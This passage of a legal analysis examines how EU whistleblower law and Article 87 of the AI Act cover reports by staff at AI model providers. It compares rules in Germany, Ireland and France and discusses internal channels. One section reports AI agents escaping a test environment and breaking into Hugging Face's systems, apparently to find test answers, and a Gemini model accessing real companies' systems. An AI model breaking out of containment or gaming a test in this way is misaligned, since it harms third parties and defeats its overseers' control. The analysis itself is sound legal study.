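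The Commission's answer was the procedure for problems that affect several companies, but that works only once somebody has noticed that a problem is shared. If three subsidiaries each receive one report about skipped safety tests and treat it as a local lapse, the group may not notice the pattern. Groups can reduce this risk by collecting anonymised summaries from their subsidiaries, though in a small subsidiary even a summary may identify someone.

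The two sides also disagreed about responsibility. The Commission holds that each entity must answer for the breaches reported to it, even when somebody else receives or investigates the reports. This gives the engineer a definite company to hold to account. Danish companies said that without control at group level, they and their managers could face penalties or damages claims under other countries' laws, according to Retsudvalget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om beskyttelse af whistleblowere* (2021), a report by the Danish parliament's legal affairs committee.

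The Commission gave no new cost figures and referred the companies to its 2018 assessment. The Danish report allows a rough estimate of the cost per channel. The government had changed its staff count to include every paid employee, whatever their hours, so about 810 more workplaces would need a channel. It raised its estimate of administrative costs by 75 million kroner for setting up channels and 7 million a year for running them. If these additional channels account for the whole increase, each would cost about 93,000 kroner (€12,000) to set up and 8,600 kroner (€1,200) a year to run.

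A group with 20 subsidiaries would then pay roughly €250,000 once and €23,000 a year, which a large company can afford. However, the estimate covers administrative burdens, and keeping a qualified investigator at every subsidiary could cost far more. Oppenhoff complained about this kind of duplication, which would leave each of the 20 local teams with few cases and less experience than a central team that handles many.

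The Commission's best argument is that the limit of 249 workers in Article 8(6) of the Directive would mean little for groups if any company in a group could share resources, whatever its size.

However, Article 8(5) lets companies of every size have a "third party" operate their channel. A subsidiary with 300 workers can therefore hire an outside law firm, and its parent arguably qualifies too, since it is legally a separate company. At the November 2021 meeting, European Commission officials maintained that a third party must be unaffiliated with the company. The Directive does not define the term, but the examples in its recitals, such as outside lawyers, fit the Commission's reading better. The result is still odd, because a subsidiary may give its reports to an outside firm but not to its parent's compliance department.

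Business federations continued to argue for group-wide channels. In August 2021, BusinessEurope and EuropeanIssuers, which represents listed companies, published a joint statement on the advantages of a group solution, titled *Transposition of the whistle-blower protection directive*. The Commission's letter was not binding, and the Commission itself acknowledged that the Court of Justice has the final say on the Directive's meaning. Governments therefore had some room to disagree with the Commission.

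### How national laws answered

Germany allows group-wide channels, although Oppenhoff had expected its legislature to follow the Commission. Section 14(1) of the Whistleblower Protection Act (*Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz*) lets an employer entrust its internal reporting office to a third party, and the government's explanatory memorandum states that this can be another company in the group, whatever the subsidiary's size. A German subsidiary with 300 workers can therefore leave the receipt and investigation of reports to its parent. The subsidiary remains responsible for stopping any breach, which meets part of the Commission's concern. Under section 14(2), employers with 50 to 249 workers may also share a reporting office.

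Ireland stayed closer to the Directive. Section 6 of the Protected Disclosures Act 2014, as amended in 2022, puts the duty on each employer with 50 or more employees. It allows employers with fewer than 250 to share resources and an authorised third party to operate a channel, but has no separate rule for groups. An Irish subsidiary with 300 workers that relies only on its parent's hotline must argue that the parent is a third party, without the support that the German memorandum gives.

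The French rules are in Article 8 of Sapin II, as amended by a law of 21 March 2022, and in a decree of 3 October 2022. Companies with fewer than 250 employees may pool both the receipt and the handling of reports. A larger company may have a third party collect reports but must handle them itself. Under the decree's version of the Commission's procedure for shared problems, a company that receives a report about another company in its group can invite the reporting person to send it there as well, or to withdraw it if the other company alone would deal with it more effectively.

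Denmark's justice ministry thought that the Directive probably ruled out group-wide channels for larger companies, but it shared the companies' worry that separate channels would protect whistleblowers less well. The amendments in Retsudvalget's report expressly allowed group-wide channels and let the justice minister withdraw the permission by regulation. The minister was to do so if it became sufficiently clear, taking into account the views of the Commission and other countries, that the Directive forbade such channels. If there was still real doubt at the December 2021 deadline, the permission would stay.

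In its 2024 review, the European Commission repeated that larger companies could not rely on group-level channels alone, and found that a few countries, which it did not name, had wrongly allowed this.

A company that follows its national law is fairly safe for now. But national courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording permits. The German arrangement looks more open to challenge than the Danish one, because the German act uses only the term "third party", which a court could read as the Commission does, whereas the Danish amendment explicitly mentions group-wide channels.

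Who reads the engineer's report depends on these differences in national law. A report made at a German subsidiary with 300 workers may go straight to headquarters, but a French subsidiary of the same size should handle the report itself, even if someone else collects it.

### Anonymous reports and penalties

Governments also had to decide whether companies must deal with anonymous reports. Commission officials told them in 2021 that accepting such reports could encourage people to come forward, and that current technology lets investigators question someone without knowing their name. About half of the national laws that the European Commission reviewed in 2024 regulate anonymous reporting. Most of these require authorities, or every organisation with a channel, to accept anonymous reports and follow up on them. A few then waive the duty to acknowledge the report, give feedback or follow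 up. The Commission objects to these waivers on the ground that organisations required by national law to accept anonymous reports must handle them like any others. According to NEIWA, national rules range from a total ban on anonymous reports to full acceptance.

Ireland, Germany and France do not impose a firm duty on companies. They differ much more in how they can act against a company that has no channel.

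| Country | Must a company follow up on anonymous reports? | Maximum penalty for having no channel |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Only if it considers this appropriate (section 5A) | Fine of €250,000, two years in prison, or both (section 14A) |
| Germany | It "should", but need not provide a channel that allows them (section 16) | Administrative fine of €20,000 (section 40) |
| France | No express duty | No specific penalty |

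The Irish maximum applies after conviction on indictment, the procedure for more serious offences. The German fine has applied only since 1 December 2023, five months after the act took effect.

These gaps are possible because Article 23 of the Directive does not require a penalty for a missing channel. It requires penalties only for hindering reports, retaliating, bringing vexatious proceedings, breaching confidentiality, and knowingly reporting or publicly disclosing false information.

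A prosecutor may struggle to show that a company hinders reporting merely by having no channel. Its staff can still go to an authority, so the company may have blocked nobody, and courts generally interpret penal provisions narrowly. The European Commission found that a few national laws define "hindering" by a closed list of acts, which makes the argument harder still. It also found that several countries set penalties too low to deter anyone.

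German law penalises hindering a report separately from failing to set up a channel. A manager who blocks the engineer's report can be fined up to €50,000, more than an employer who never set up a channel. In France, anyone who obstructs a report risks a year in prison and a €15,000 fine, but to punish an employer for a missing channel on this basis, a prosecutor would have to show that its absence amounted to obstruction.

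Companies also have a practical reason to set up a channel, even where the fine for not having one is small or non-existent. Oppenhoff warned in 2021 that if companies relied on a generous national law, their staff might go straight to the authorities, which they can do without permission.

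## 2024: how Article 87 brought AI Act breaches under the Directive

Most national whistleblower laws are older than the AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024. Parliament and the Council linked the Act to the Directive with one sentence, Article 87. They did not add the Act to the list of laws in the Directive's Annex, although that was how the EU usually extended the Directive. Whether a company must accept the engineer's report about a missing risk assessment therefore depends partly on the country.

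### What the sentence covers

Article 87 applies the Directive both to reporting infringements of the AI Act and to protecting the people who report them. The reference to reporting matters more for companies because it brings in the Directive's rules on internal channels, including the deadlines of seven days for acknowledging a report and three months for giving feedback. If the article mentioned only protection, the engineer's employer could not retaliate, but it would arguably not have to acknowledge the report or give feedback. Recital 172, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces with the article, gives only one reason for applying the Directive, which is that people who report infringements of the Act should have protection under EU law.

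The English text of Article 87 uses the word "infringements", while the Directive uses "breaches", which it defines broadly. A company would have a weak case if it relied on this difference to argue that the engineer can report a skipped risk assessment but not a rushed one that formally complies. Article 87 applies the whole Directive, including its definitions. The German versions of both laws also use the same word, *Verstöße*, and all language versions of an EU law have equal authority.

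### Why the date is 2 August 2026

Article 87 has no date of its own, so its starting date comes from Article 113. Under that article, the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and generally applies from 2 August 2026, but some provisions have different dates. For example, the bans on certain AI practices applied from February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose AI models from August 2025. Article 87 is in Chapter IX, where the only original exception was Article 78, on confidentiality, so Article 87 applies from 2 August 2026.

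This left a one-year gap. From August 2025 a model provider could breach the AI Act by skipping a risk assessment, but Article 87 did not yet protect an engineer who reported it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. Article 87 still applies from that general date, because the Omnibus changed only the exceptions in Article 113 and amended no articles between 77 and 95. Its recitals also repeat 2 August 2026 as the general date.

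The postponement affects what people can report. A company that sells software for sorting job applications cannot breach the high-risk requirements before they apply in December 2027. An employee who warns in November 2027 that the company will ignore the requirements might still qualify for protection, since the Directive also covers breaches that are very likely to occur.

Because Article 87 refers to the AI Act as a whole, it also covers any duty the EU adds later. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned, within limits, AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Staff who find that their company sells such a system can report it under the Directive.

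The date of the report probably matters more than the date of the breach, because Article 87 applies the Directive to "the reporting of infringements". If the engineer's company released a model in January 2026 without the required assessment, Article 87 should cover a report about it made in September 2026. A report made in July 2026 would probably be too early to be covered, even if the company dismissed the engineer for it in October.

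### The missing entry in the Annex

The Directive defines its scope mainly by a list. Article 2(1)(a) covers breaches of the acts named in the Annex, in ten areas ranging from public procurement to data protection. Article 2 also covers breaches that affect the EU's financial interests or relate to the internal market. Article 5's definition of a breach refers back to Article 2, so on a literal reading, a violation of any other law is not a breach.

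When the EU wants the Directive to cover a new law, it normally adds that law to the Annex. The AI Act is not among the six amending acts listed in the Directive's consolidated version of 30 December 2024. Those six acts each added an entry to the Annex, and they concern crowdfunding, large online platforms (the Digital Markets Act), crypto-assets, fluorinated greenhouse gases, money laundering and companies' duties to check their supply chains.

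The consolidated version is incomplete. A November 2024 regulation on products made with forced labour also adds itself to the Annex, in a clause that the legal database Better Regulation reproduces in *Article 36 Amendment to Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2024). But the AI Act was still missing from the Annex in the summer of 2026. The Digital Omnibus was an obvious opportunity to add it, but it amended only the AI Act and two regulations on aviation and machinery.

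According to its full title, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act, amends Directive (EU) 2020/1828 on collective lawsuits by consumers, which also has an annex of covered laws, so its drafters knew how to amend such an annex. The Digital Markets Act had amended both that directive and the Whistleblower Directive. The AI Act's drafters may have thought that Article 87 made an entry in the Whistleblower Directive's annex unnecessary, or they may have overlooked it.

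The Commission may yet propose an entry. Article 27 of the Directive required the Commission to evaluate the Directive by 17 December 2025 and consider extending it to further laws. The evaluation was still under way in April 2026, according to the Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026).

### Is Article 87 enough without national law?

The missing entry in the Annex may not matter, because Article 87 is part of a regulation and so applies directly. It is also newer than the Directive and of equal rank, so it can extend the Directive's scope without amending the Annex. If this is right, every company with 50 or more workers has had to accept reports about AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026, even where the national whistleblower law does not cover such breaches.

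The Digital Markets Act supports this view. It is listed in the Annex and also contains almost the same sentence as Article 87. According to its recitals, the listing serves legal certainty, and the Directive applies to reports about Digital Markets Act breaches even where governments have not updated their laws. If that sentence was enough to bring those breaches under the Directive, it should also be enough for AI Act breaches. However, the AI Act has no such recital, and recitals cannot create duties by themselves.

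A bigger difficulty is that the Directive's duties bind governments rather than companies. A court might decide that Article 87 turns the more precise rules, such as the seven-day limit, into direct duties for companies. That would be harder for rules that leave governments a choice, such as those on anonymous reports. A court could hardly punish a company on this basis either, because a directive cannot create criminal liability without a national law, and the same would probably hold for a directive that a regulation extends.

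The German government's position was ambiguous. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the government's bill to implement the AI Act, states that companies' duties come from the directly applicable AI Act and that the bill creates no new ones. Yet the bill also adds the AI Act to Germany's whistleblower law. If the statement applies to whistleblowing too, the addition only confirms duties companies already had. But the statement comes from the bill's cost estimate, and the bill is mostly about authorities, support for innovation and fines, so the statement is weak evidence of what the government thought about Article 87.

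On a more cautious view, Article 87 obliges governments to extend their laws, and a company's duty begins only when national law covers the AI Act. The Directive works this way for every other subject. In mid-2025 Koivula and Koch, who work for the Future of Life Institute and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, wrote in a guide for whistleblowers that Member States had yet to include the AI Act in their whistleblower laws, and that some might be late.

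If a government transposes the change late, whether its existing law covers AI Act breaches depends largely on how far its wording lets courts interpret it in line with EU law. A court might be able to read the AI Act into a law that covers "EU rules on product safety", for example, but it cannot simply add an entry to a law that copies the Annex as a closed list. In a country with a closed list, a company could tell the engineer that its channel does not cover the AI Act without breaking the national whistleblower law. The engineer might be able to claim damages from the state, as with any late transposition.

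The Directive may have covered AI Act breaches all along. Article 2(1)(c) covers breaches relating to the internal market, including breaches of competition and State aid rules. The AI Act harmonises the rules for selling AI in the EU, partly to improve the functioning of the internal market. A company that skips its risk assessment may also gain an advantage over competitors that do one. On this reading, if national law reproduces Article 2(1)(c), a model provider has had to accept reports about its AI Act duties since August 2025.

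This reading is too broad. Much of EU law on products, services and consumers serves the internal market, including many of the acts in the Annex. If Article 2(1)(c) covered all of that law, there would have been little reason to list those acts, to add the crypto-assets regulation later or to write Article 87. A court is therefore unlikely to base a company's duty on this reading. The reading may be more useful to the engineer, whose protection requires only a reasonable belief that the Directive covers the report.

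A company that rejects AI Act reports because its national law omits them is taking a risk, even though national law is the safest guide to what a court would require of it. A court might decide that Article 87 applies directly, and the reported facts may also breach data protection rules or another law that the national act already covers. The company has to run the channel anyway, so accepting the report adds little work.

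### Germany, Ireland and France

Germany had to amend its law because section 2(1) of the Whistleblower Protection Act lists the kinds of breach it covers. Its AI implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), added violations of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 to the list as number 10. The change took effect on 29 July 2026, four days before Article 87 applied. Since then, whether Article 87 is enough by itself has mattered little to German companies. If the engineer works in Germany, the company must handle the September report like any other.

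The timing was tight because the change was part of a larger law that also names the authorities supervising AI in Germany. The AI Act required countries to name them by 2 August 2025, but the government didn't send its bill, marked as especially urgent, to the upper house until February 2026.

Number 10 does not refer to a particular version of the AI Act, whereas the implementing law's rule on fines for failing to explain certain AI decisions cites the version of 13 June 2024. Number 10 therefore presumably covers duties that the EU adds later, such as the ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent.

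Ireland did not need an amendment to cover AI Act breaches, because section 5 of the Protected Disclosures Act 2014 covers a failure to comply with any legal obligation, apart from those under the worker's own contract. An engineer in Dublin could therefore report a skipped assessment as soon as the AI Act's duties on model providers applied. The Irish act also covers dangers to people's health or safety, so the engineer might be able to report a dangerous model even if the company had fully complied with the AI Act.

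French law is similarly broad. Article 6 of Sapin II covers violations of EU law in general, as well as crimes and threats to the public interest. The whistleblower must act in good faith and without direct financial reward. Article 2(2) of the Directive expressly allows member states to go beyond its list.

| Country | What the whistleblower law covers | Covers model providers' AI Act breaches since |
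|---|---|---|
| Germany | Listed kinds of breach | 29 July 2026 |
| Ireland | Breaches of any legal obligation, except the worker's own contract | 2 August 2025 |
| France | Any violation of EU law | 2 August 2025 |

If the engineer had reported a missing assessment in March 2026, a company in Dublin or Paris with 50 or more workers would have had to follow up. A company in Berlin could have treated the report as an ordinary complaint, unless the facts also pointed to a crime or another breach on the German list.

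A country with a broad law may still have no dedicated authority for reports about AI. Ireland had not yet designated one when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, although people could report to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, the country's general whistleblowing office.

### AI reports that the Directive covered before August 2026

Some reports about AI fell within the Directive's scope long before Article 87 applied, because the conduct also breached a law listed in the Annex. Koivula and Koch mention laws on product safety, consumer protection, data protection and information security. These laws still matter for people who reported before August 2026 and for people in countries whose whistleblower laws do not yet cover the AI Act.

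Data protection is probably the most useful of these fields to people who work for model providers. The Annex includes the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to personal data whatever technology a company uses. An engineer who discovered in 2024 that their company was training a model on users' private conversations without a legal basis could have reported this as a breach of the GDPR. The company would have had to handle the report like any other under the Directive.

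Product safety law helps them less. The Annex covers general product safety and the EU's harmonised rules for manufactured products. According to the recitals as adopted (European Union, 2019), businesses in the manufacturing and distribution chain are the main source of evidence about unsafe products. A worker at a robot manufacturer could therefore report that the AI meant to stop a robot near people often fails to notice them. A language model that people use through a website is not obviously a manufactured product, so staff at its provider could rarely rely on these rules.

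For information security, the Annex lists a 2016 directive, which the EU has since replaced with a stricter one. Both apply to particular kinds of organisation, such as energy companies and cloud providers. Weak protection of a model's weights might have breached these rules if the developer also ran a cloud service on the same systems. Otherwise, an engineer who found that outsiders could easily steal the weights might have had no covered breach to report before August 2026. Since then, people have been able to report inadequate cybersecurity at the provider of a model with systemic risk as a breach of Article 55 of the AI Act, an example that Koivula and Koch give.

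None of these laws requires the risk assessment that the engineer could not find. Before August 2026, the engineer would have needed another legal basis for a report, and consumer law might have offered one. The Annex includes the directive on unfair commercial practices, which prohibits misleading claims to consumers. If the company had advertised its chatbot as having passed a full risk assessment, the engineer could have reported the advertisement. The company would then have had to look for the assessment to find out whether the claim was true.

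## August 2025: which concerns at a model provider count as AI Act breaches

The AI Act itself has required the missing assessment since 2 August 2025, when its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply, so the engineer does not need to rely on consumer law. Article 87 covers only breaches of the Act, so a concern about a model falls under it only if the concern relates to one of these duties.

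### The duties a provider can breach

Every model provider has four main duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* adds four more for providers of models with systemic risk.

| Duty | Example of a breach that staff could report |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, including evaluation results (Article 53) | The file omits a test that went badly |
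| Document the model's capabilities and limitations for companies that build on it (Article 53) | The documentation hides a known weakness |
| Have a policy to comply with copyright law, including opt-outs by rights holders (Article 53) | The company has no such policy |
| Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content (Article 53) | The summary omits a major source |
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave (Article 55) | Nobody carried out adversarial tests |
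| Assess and mitigate systemic risks (Article 55) | The engineer's missing assessment |
| Track, document and report serious incidents (Article 55) | The company conceals a death that its model helped to cause |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks (Article 55) | Former contractors can still copy the model's weights |

Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. An employee could therefore report that their company was understating a model's capabilities to avoid notifying the Commission.

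If a company releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information, it does not have to prepare either kind of documentation. It still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Under Article 111(3), providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to take the necessary steps to comply (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 111*). If the engineer's report in September 2026 concerned a model from 2024, the missing assessment would probably not be a breach yet. The engineer could still report a plan to ignore the 2027 deadline, with good evidence of it. The extra time matters less at the leading developers, which replace their models often.

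### Applying the Directive's tests

At a model provider, the Directive covers proven violations, reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to happen, attempts to conceal breaches, and acts that defeat the purpose of a rule.

A suspicion needs some basis in what the person has seen. The engineer has enough of one, having looked for the assessment and asked the colleagues who should know about it. Someone on another team who has never heard of an assessment has a much weaker basis, since large companies do not send every document to everyone.

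Concealment can be reportable even when the underlying problem is small. For example, the company might assess the model a month after release and backdate the document. The assessment now exists, but the false date hides that the company released the model without one.

The purpose test matters most for duties that a company can fulfil on paper. Article 53 requires a policy for identifying and respecting copyright opt-outs. If a company writes such a policy but runs a web crawler that ignores it, an employee who reports the crawler is reporting a breach. The company could argue that it has the policy the article requires, but failing to apply the policy defeats its purpose. The same reasoning applies if the company runs its adversarial tests on a weaker version of the model than the one it sells.

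### A skipped evaluation

The engineer's own case is covered, though the legal reason changes on the day of release.

Before release, the company can argue that it has no duty under Article 55 yet, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". But if the release is next week and nobody is working on an assessment, a breach is very likely, and the engineer can already report it. If the release is eight months away, the company may not have started yet, and the report is much weaker. Once the model is on the EU market, the missing assessment is an actual breach. The engineer does not have to explain any of this in the report.

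A poor evaluation is harder to judge than a missing one because Article 55 requires evaluation with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", which leaves room for disagreement. An engineer who reports that the testers never gave the model the software tools that customers will give it has identified a specific defect, while one who would have chosen a different benchmark probably has only a professional disagreement.

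### An unreported serious incident

A company that hides a serious incident from the AI Office breaches Article 55. The difficulty is in deciding which incidents are serious.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition in Article 3(49). A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
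- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition refers to AI systems, whereas Article 55 concerns models, so somebody has to trace the harm from a system back to the model inside it. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents is little help because it covers high-risk systems and expressly excludes the duty to report incidents involving models with systemic risk.

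The Commission has since published a reporting template for those incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that submitting a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company therefore has less excuse for not reporting while its lawyers assess fault.

If a chatbot's medical advice puts someone in hospital and the company decides to tell nobody, an employee who reports this has a strong case. If the same advice alarms a tester but reaches no patient, the company has no serious incident to report. The employee might still have a case under the duty to mitigate systemic risks, since dangerous advice may show that the company has not done so.

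It can also be unclear whether a report is late, because Article 55 requires reporting "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. If the company has not reported the hospital case after three days, it may simply still be establishing the facts. If it told staff that same day never to mention the case, that would already suggest a likely breach and an attempt to conceal it.

### A broken company policy

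Suppose a company's published safety policy promises two weeks of testing by outside experts before every release, and managers cut this to three days to beat a competitor. Articles 53 and 55 require neither two weeks of testing nor outside experts, so an employee who reports only that the company broke its promise is not reporting a breach of the AI Act.

This could change if three days were too few for the testers to attempt the most important tests. The evaluation may then fall short of Article 55, and the engineer should describe the missing tests rather than the broken promise. The policy may also be part of how the company shows that it complies. Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice to show compliance, and those that don't must demonstrate other adequate means of complying. Breaking a commitment under the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 is therefore not automatically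 a breach of the Act, but the company loses some of its evidence of compliance and may have no other evidence to replace it.

The broader Irish and French laws might still protect the engineer without any breach of the AI Act.

### A dangerous result before release

In the hardest case, tests show that a model still under development gives effective help with building a weapon. The company has not offered the model to anyone.

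The result itself is not a breach, because the tests are meant to find such results, but the company's response to it can be. If the company plans to release the model in Europe without fixing the problem, an employee can report a likely breach of the duty to mitigate systemic risks. If it plans to leave the result out of the technical documentation, that is a likely breach of Article 53. If it stops the project and deletes the model, there is nothing to report under the AI Act.

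A company that keeps the model for its own use falls between these cases. Whether the Act covers it depends on the research exemptions, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity before a model is placed on the market or put into service. According to the recitals, the aim is to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, and the exemption extends to research on future products.

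Zhang Ying argues for a narrow reading of the Act in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), published on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models in pre-market research, and a provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU. Under these definitions, all the duties start at release, and none apply to a model that never leaves the company. Zhang sees this as a structural gap in the law, which assumes a finished model.

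There is a good argument against this reading, at least for the most capable models. Recital 97, as summarised in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts purely internal uses only if they are not essential to a product or service for others, do not affect people's rights, and do not involve a model with systemic risk. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research similarly argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, and that Article 2(8) exempts only earlier activities, such as training and experiments. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) concludes that companies cannot assume that models they keep in-house are exempt.

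This wider reading relies heavily on a recital, which cannot override the definitions in the articles. Even on this reading, a model that only staff in California use may not be covered, because the Act defines putting a system into service for one's own purposes as use "in the Union". Koivula and Koch concluded that it would remain unclear whether whistleblowers are protected when they report risks that arise solely from internal deployment.

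The case is therefore doubtful. A report about a model that is only being tested and has no planned release is probably outside the Act, but one about a systemic-risk model that staff in Dublin already use every day to run the company's services is probably covered.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 showed why this distinction can matter. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an isolated environment. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that AI agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test, and nobody seems to have told them to break in.

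According to OpenAI's own account, described in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), an internal team had a warning in late May, when it saw models under test reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

Suppose an employee in Berlin had seen such an alert in September 2026, when Article 87 already applied, and had reported that a test was not contained and that the team was continuing anyway. Would that report concern a breach of the AI Act?

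A concern about testing a model already on the EU market could well count as an AI Act breach. Article 2(8) exempts only activity before a model is placed on the market, so it does not cover later tests of the same model. The employee could point to the duty to mitigate systemic risks or the duty to keep the model secure. The exemption is much more likely to apply to a model that exists only inside the company. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market by the time of the July incident, the agents involved used both kinds of model. OpenAI later found that the internal model had played the larger part. An employee watching an alert could hardly be expected to know which model had caused it.

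The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory to gather data, which describes a planned trial much better than a model escaping a test and attacking a real company. Article 2(8) also requires exempt activities to comply with other EU law. If the agents had obtained personal data, for example, the Whistleblower Directive might cover the report through data protection law, whatever the status of the model.

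Whether OpenAI had to report the incident to the AI Office is a separate question. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it did, but that the Act may not require reports of future incidents. OpenAI did inform the AI Office, so there was no failure to notify for an employee to report. The harm is also hard to fit into the definition of a serious incident. Nobody was hurt, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial damage as limited, so the incident would have to qualify as serious harm to property or an infringement of rights such as data protection. However, Article 55 does not expressly say that the incident must involve a model that the company has released. A provider with one systemic-risk model on the market might therefore have to report what another of its models does in a laboratory, although the exemption suggests otherwise.

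Arnold and Llerena found that laws in California, New York and Illinois arguably did not require a report either. Three of the four kinds of incident in those laws involve actual harm well beyond what happened. The fourth requires, among other things, that a model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

The Commission's AI Office has asked providers of the most advanced models about security, including whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of, although some lawyers maintain that the exemption puts testing outside the Act (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These questions suggest that the Commission thinks the Act covers at least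 part of what happened, but only a court can settle the point.

The problem is likely to come up again. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a security test, and Anthropic has reported similar incidents.

### Can staff be expected to classify their concern?

One objection is that nobody on an engineering team can do this analysis. The employee with the September alert would have to know which model caused it, whether that model was on the EU market, what else the company used it for, and how a court would read Article 2(8).

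In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and later saw that the models had pursued their tasks by misaligned means, using strategies their developer did not want. The first description points towards the duty of cybersecurity and the second towards the duty to mitigate systemic risks. An employee cannot be expected to recognise the misalignment on the day of the incident when the company needed weeks and a full investigation to do so.

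Under the Directive, the employee needs only reasonable grounds for believing that the report falls within its scope. When lawyers disagree in print about whether the Act covers internal models, an employer will struggle to persuade a court that an engineer was unreasonable to think that it does.

This answer works less well when a company breaks its own policy. An engineer who knows that the two-week testing period is only an internal rule has no obvious reason to think EU law requires it. The engineer would have a reason if the company's website described the policy as its way of complying with the AI Act.

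A court also decides what was reasonable only after the engineer has reported and perhaps lost their job, and people who can't predict the result may stay silent. Campaigners made the same complaint in 2019 about the exceptions to compulsory internal reporting. Getting advice before reporting can reduce the risk. Koivula and Koch mention Third Opinion, an AI Whistleblower Initiative service that lets insiders ask experts questions anonymously without revealing confidential information. In Ireland, people can ask the Protected Disclosures Commissioner's office whether a disclosure would qualify before they make it.

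### How a provider should receive borderline reports

An employee's reasonable belief that they are reporting a breach matters more to their protection than to the company's duties. The Directive requires companies to follow up on reports of breaches, and a report about something that no covered law regulates is arguably not a report of a breach, even if the employee reasonably believed it was. A company could therefore be barred from retaliating against an engineer but have no duty to give them feedback.

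A company would be unwise to rely on this when a report arrives, because it usually can't tell whether the report is covered until it has looked into the facts, and by then the seven days for acknowledgment may have passed. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about incident reporting. They argue that the law should not require information about how serious an event was before a report is made, since the purpose of reporting is to produce that information. The designated person should therefore acknowledge every report that could plausibly concern a legal duty, even if it cites no article of the AI Act, keep the engineer's identity confidential from the start, and decide about scope later.

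The classification of the September alert depends on which models were running, whether any of them was on the EU market, and whether staff used them for anything besides research. The next step is to ask for these facts. The engineer may know some of them, and the company can find out the rest. The lawyer who approved the test because of the research exemption should not decide whether the exemption is also grounds for closing the report.

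If an engineer reports that a model may be getting out of its test environment, somebody has to be able to stop the test within the hour. The reporting procedure can take up to three months, so the designated person should pass the technical facts to the incident team at once, without the engineer's name or details that would reveal it.

If the company concludes that a report is outside the Directive, it should tell the engineer so, explain why, and say who will deal with the safety concern instead. It should also record the facts behind its decision, because they may change. For example, it may reasonably classify a report as outside the AI Act in September because no release is planned. If the sales team has started offering the model to customers by November, the company should reopen the case without waiting for the engineer to report it again.

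## 2025: the Code of Practice and the AI Office's reporting channel

Model providers had duties on systemic risk for a year before Article 87 applied, and two steps in 2025 partly made up for this delay. In July, independent experts completed the Code of Practice, which describes how to recognise a company whose staff feel free to raise concerns. In November, the AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers. Both still matter now that the Directive applies, because they reach some people and some concerns that it leaves out.

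### The reporting indicators in Measure 8.3

The *Code of Practice* (2025) has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is meant for providers of models with systemic risk and contains ten commitments, each divided into measures. Under Measure 8.3, signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture" and to make sure the people responsible for systemic risks take a reasoned and balanced approach to them.

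The Measure gives seven examples of indicators of such a culture. Some concern leadership, incentives and the freedom to challenge decisions. Four concern reporting:

- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks and know the channels for doing so.
- Staff actively use the internal channels, and the company acts on their reports appropriately.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find, for instance on its website.
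- The company does not retaliate against people who give competent authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

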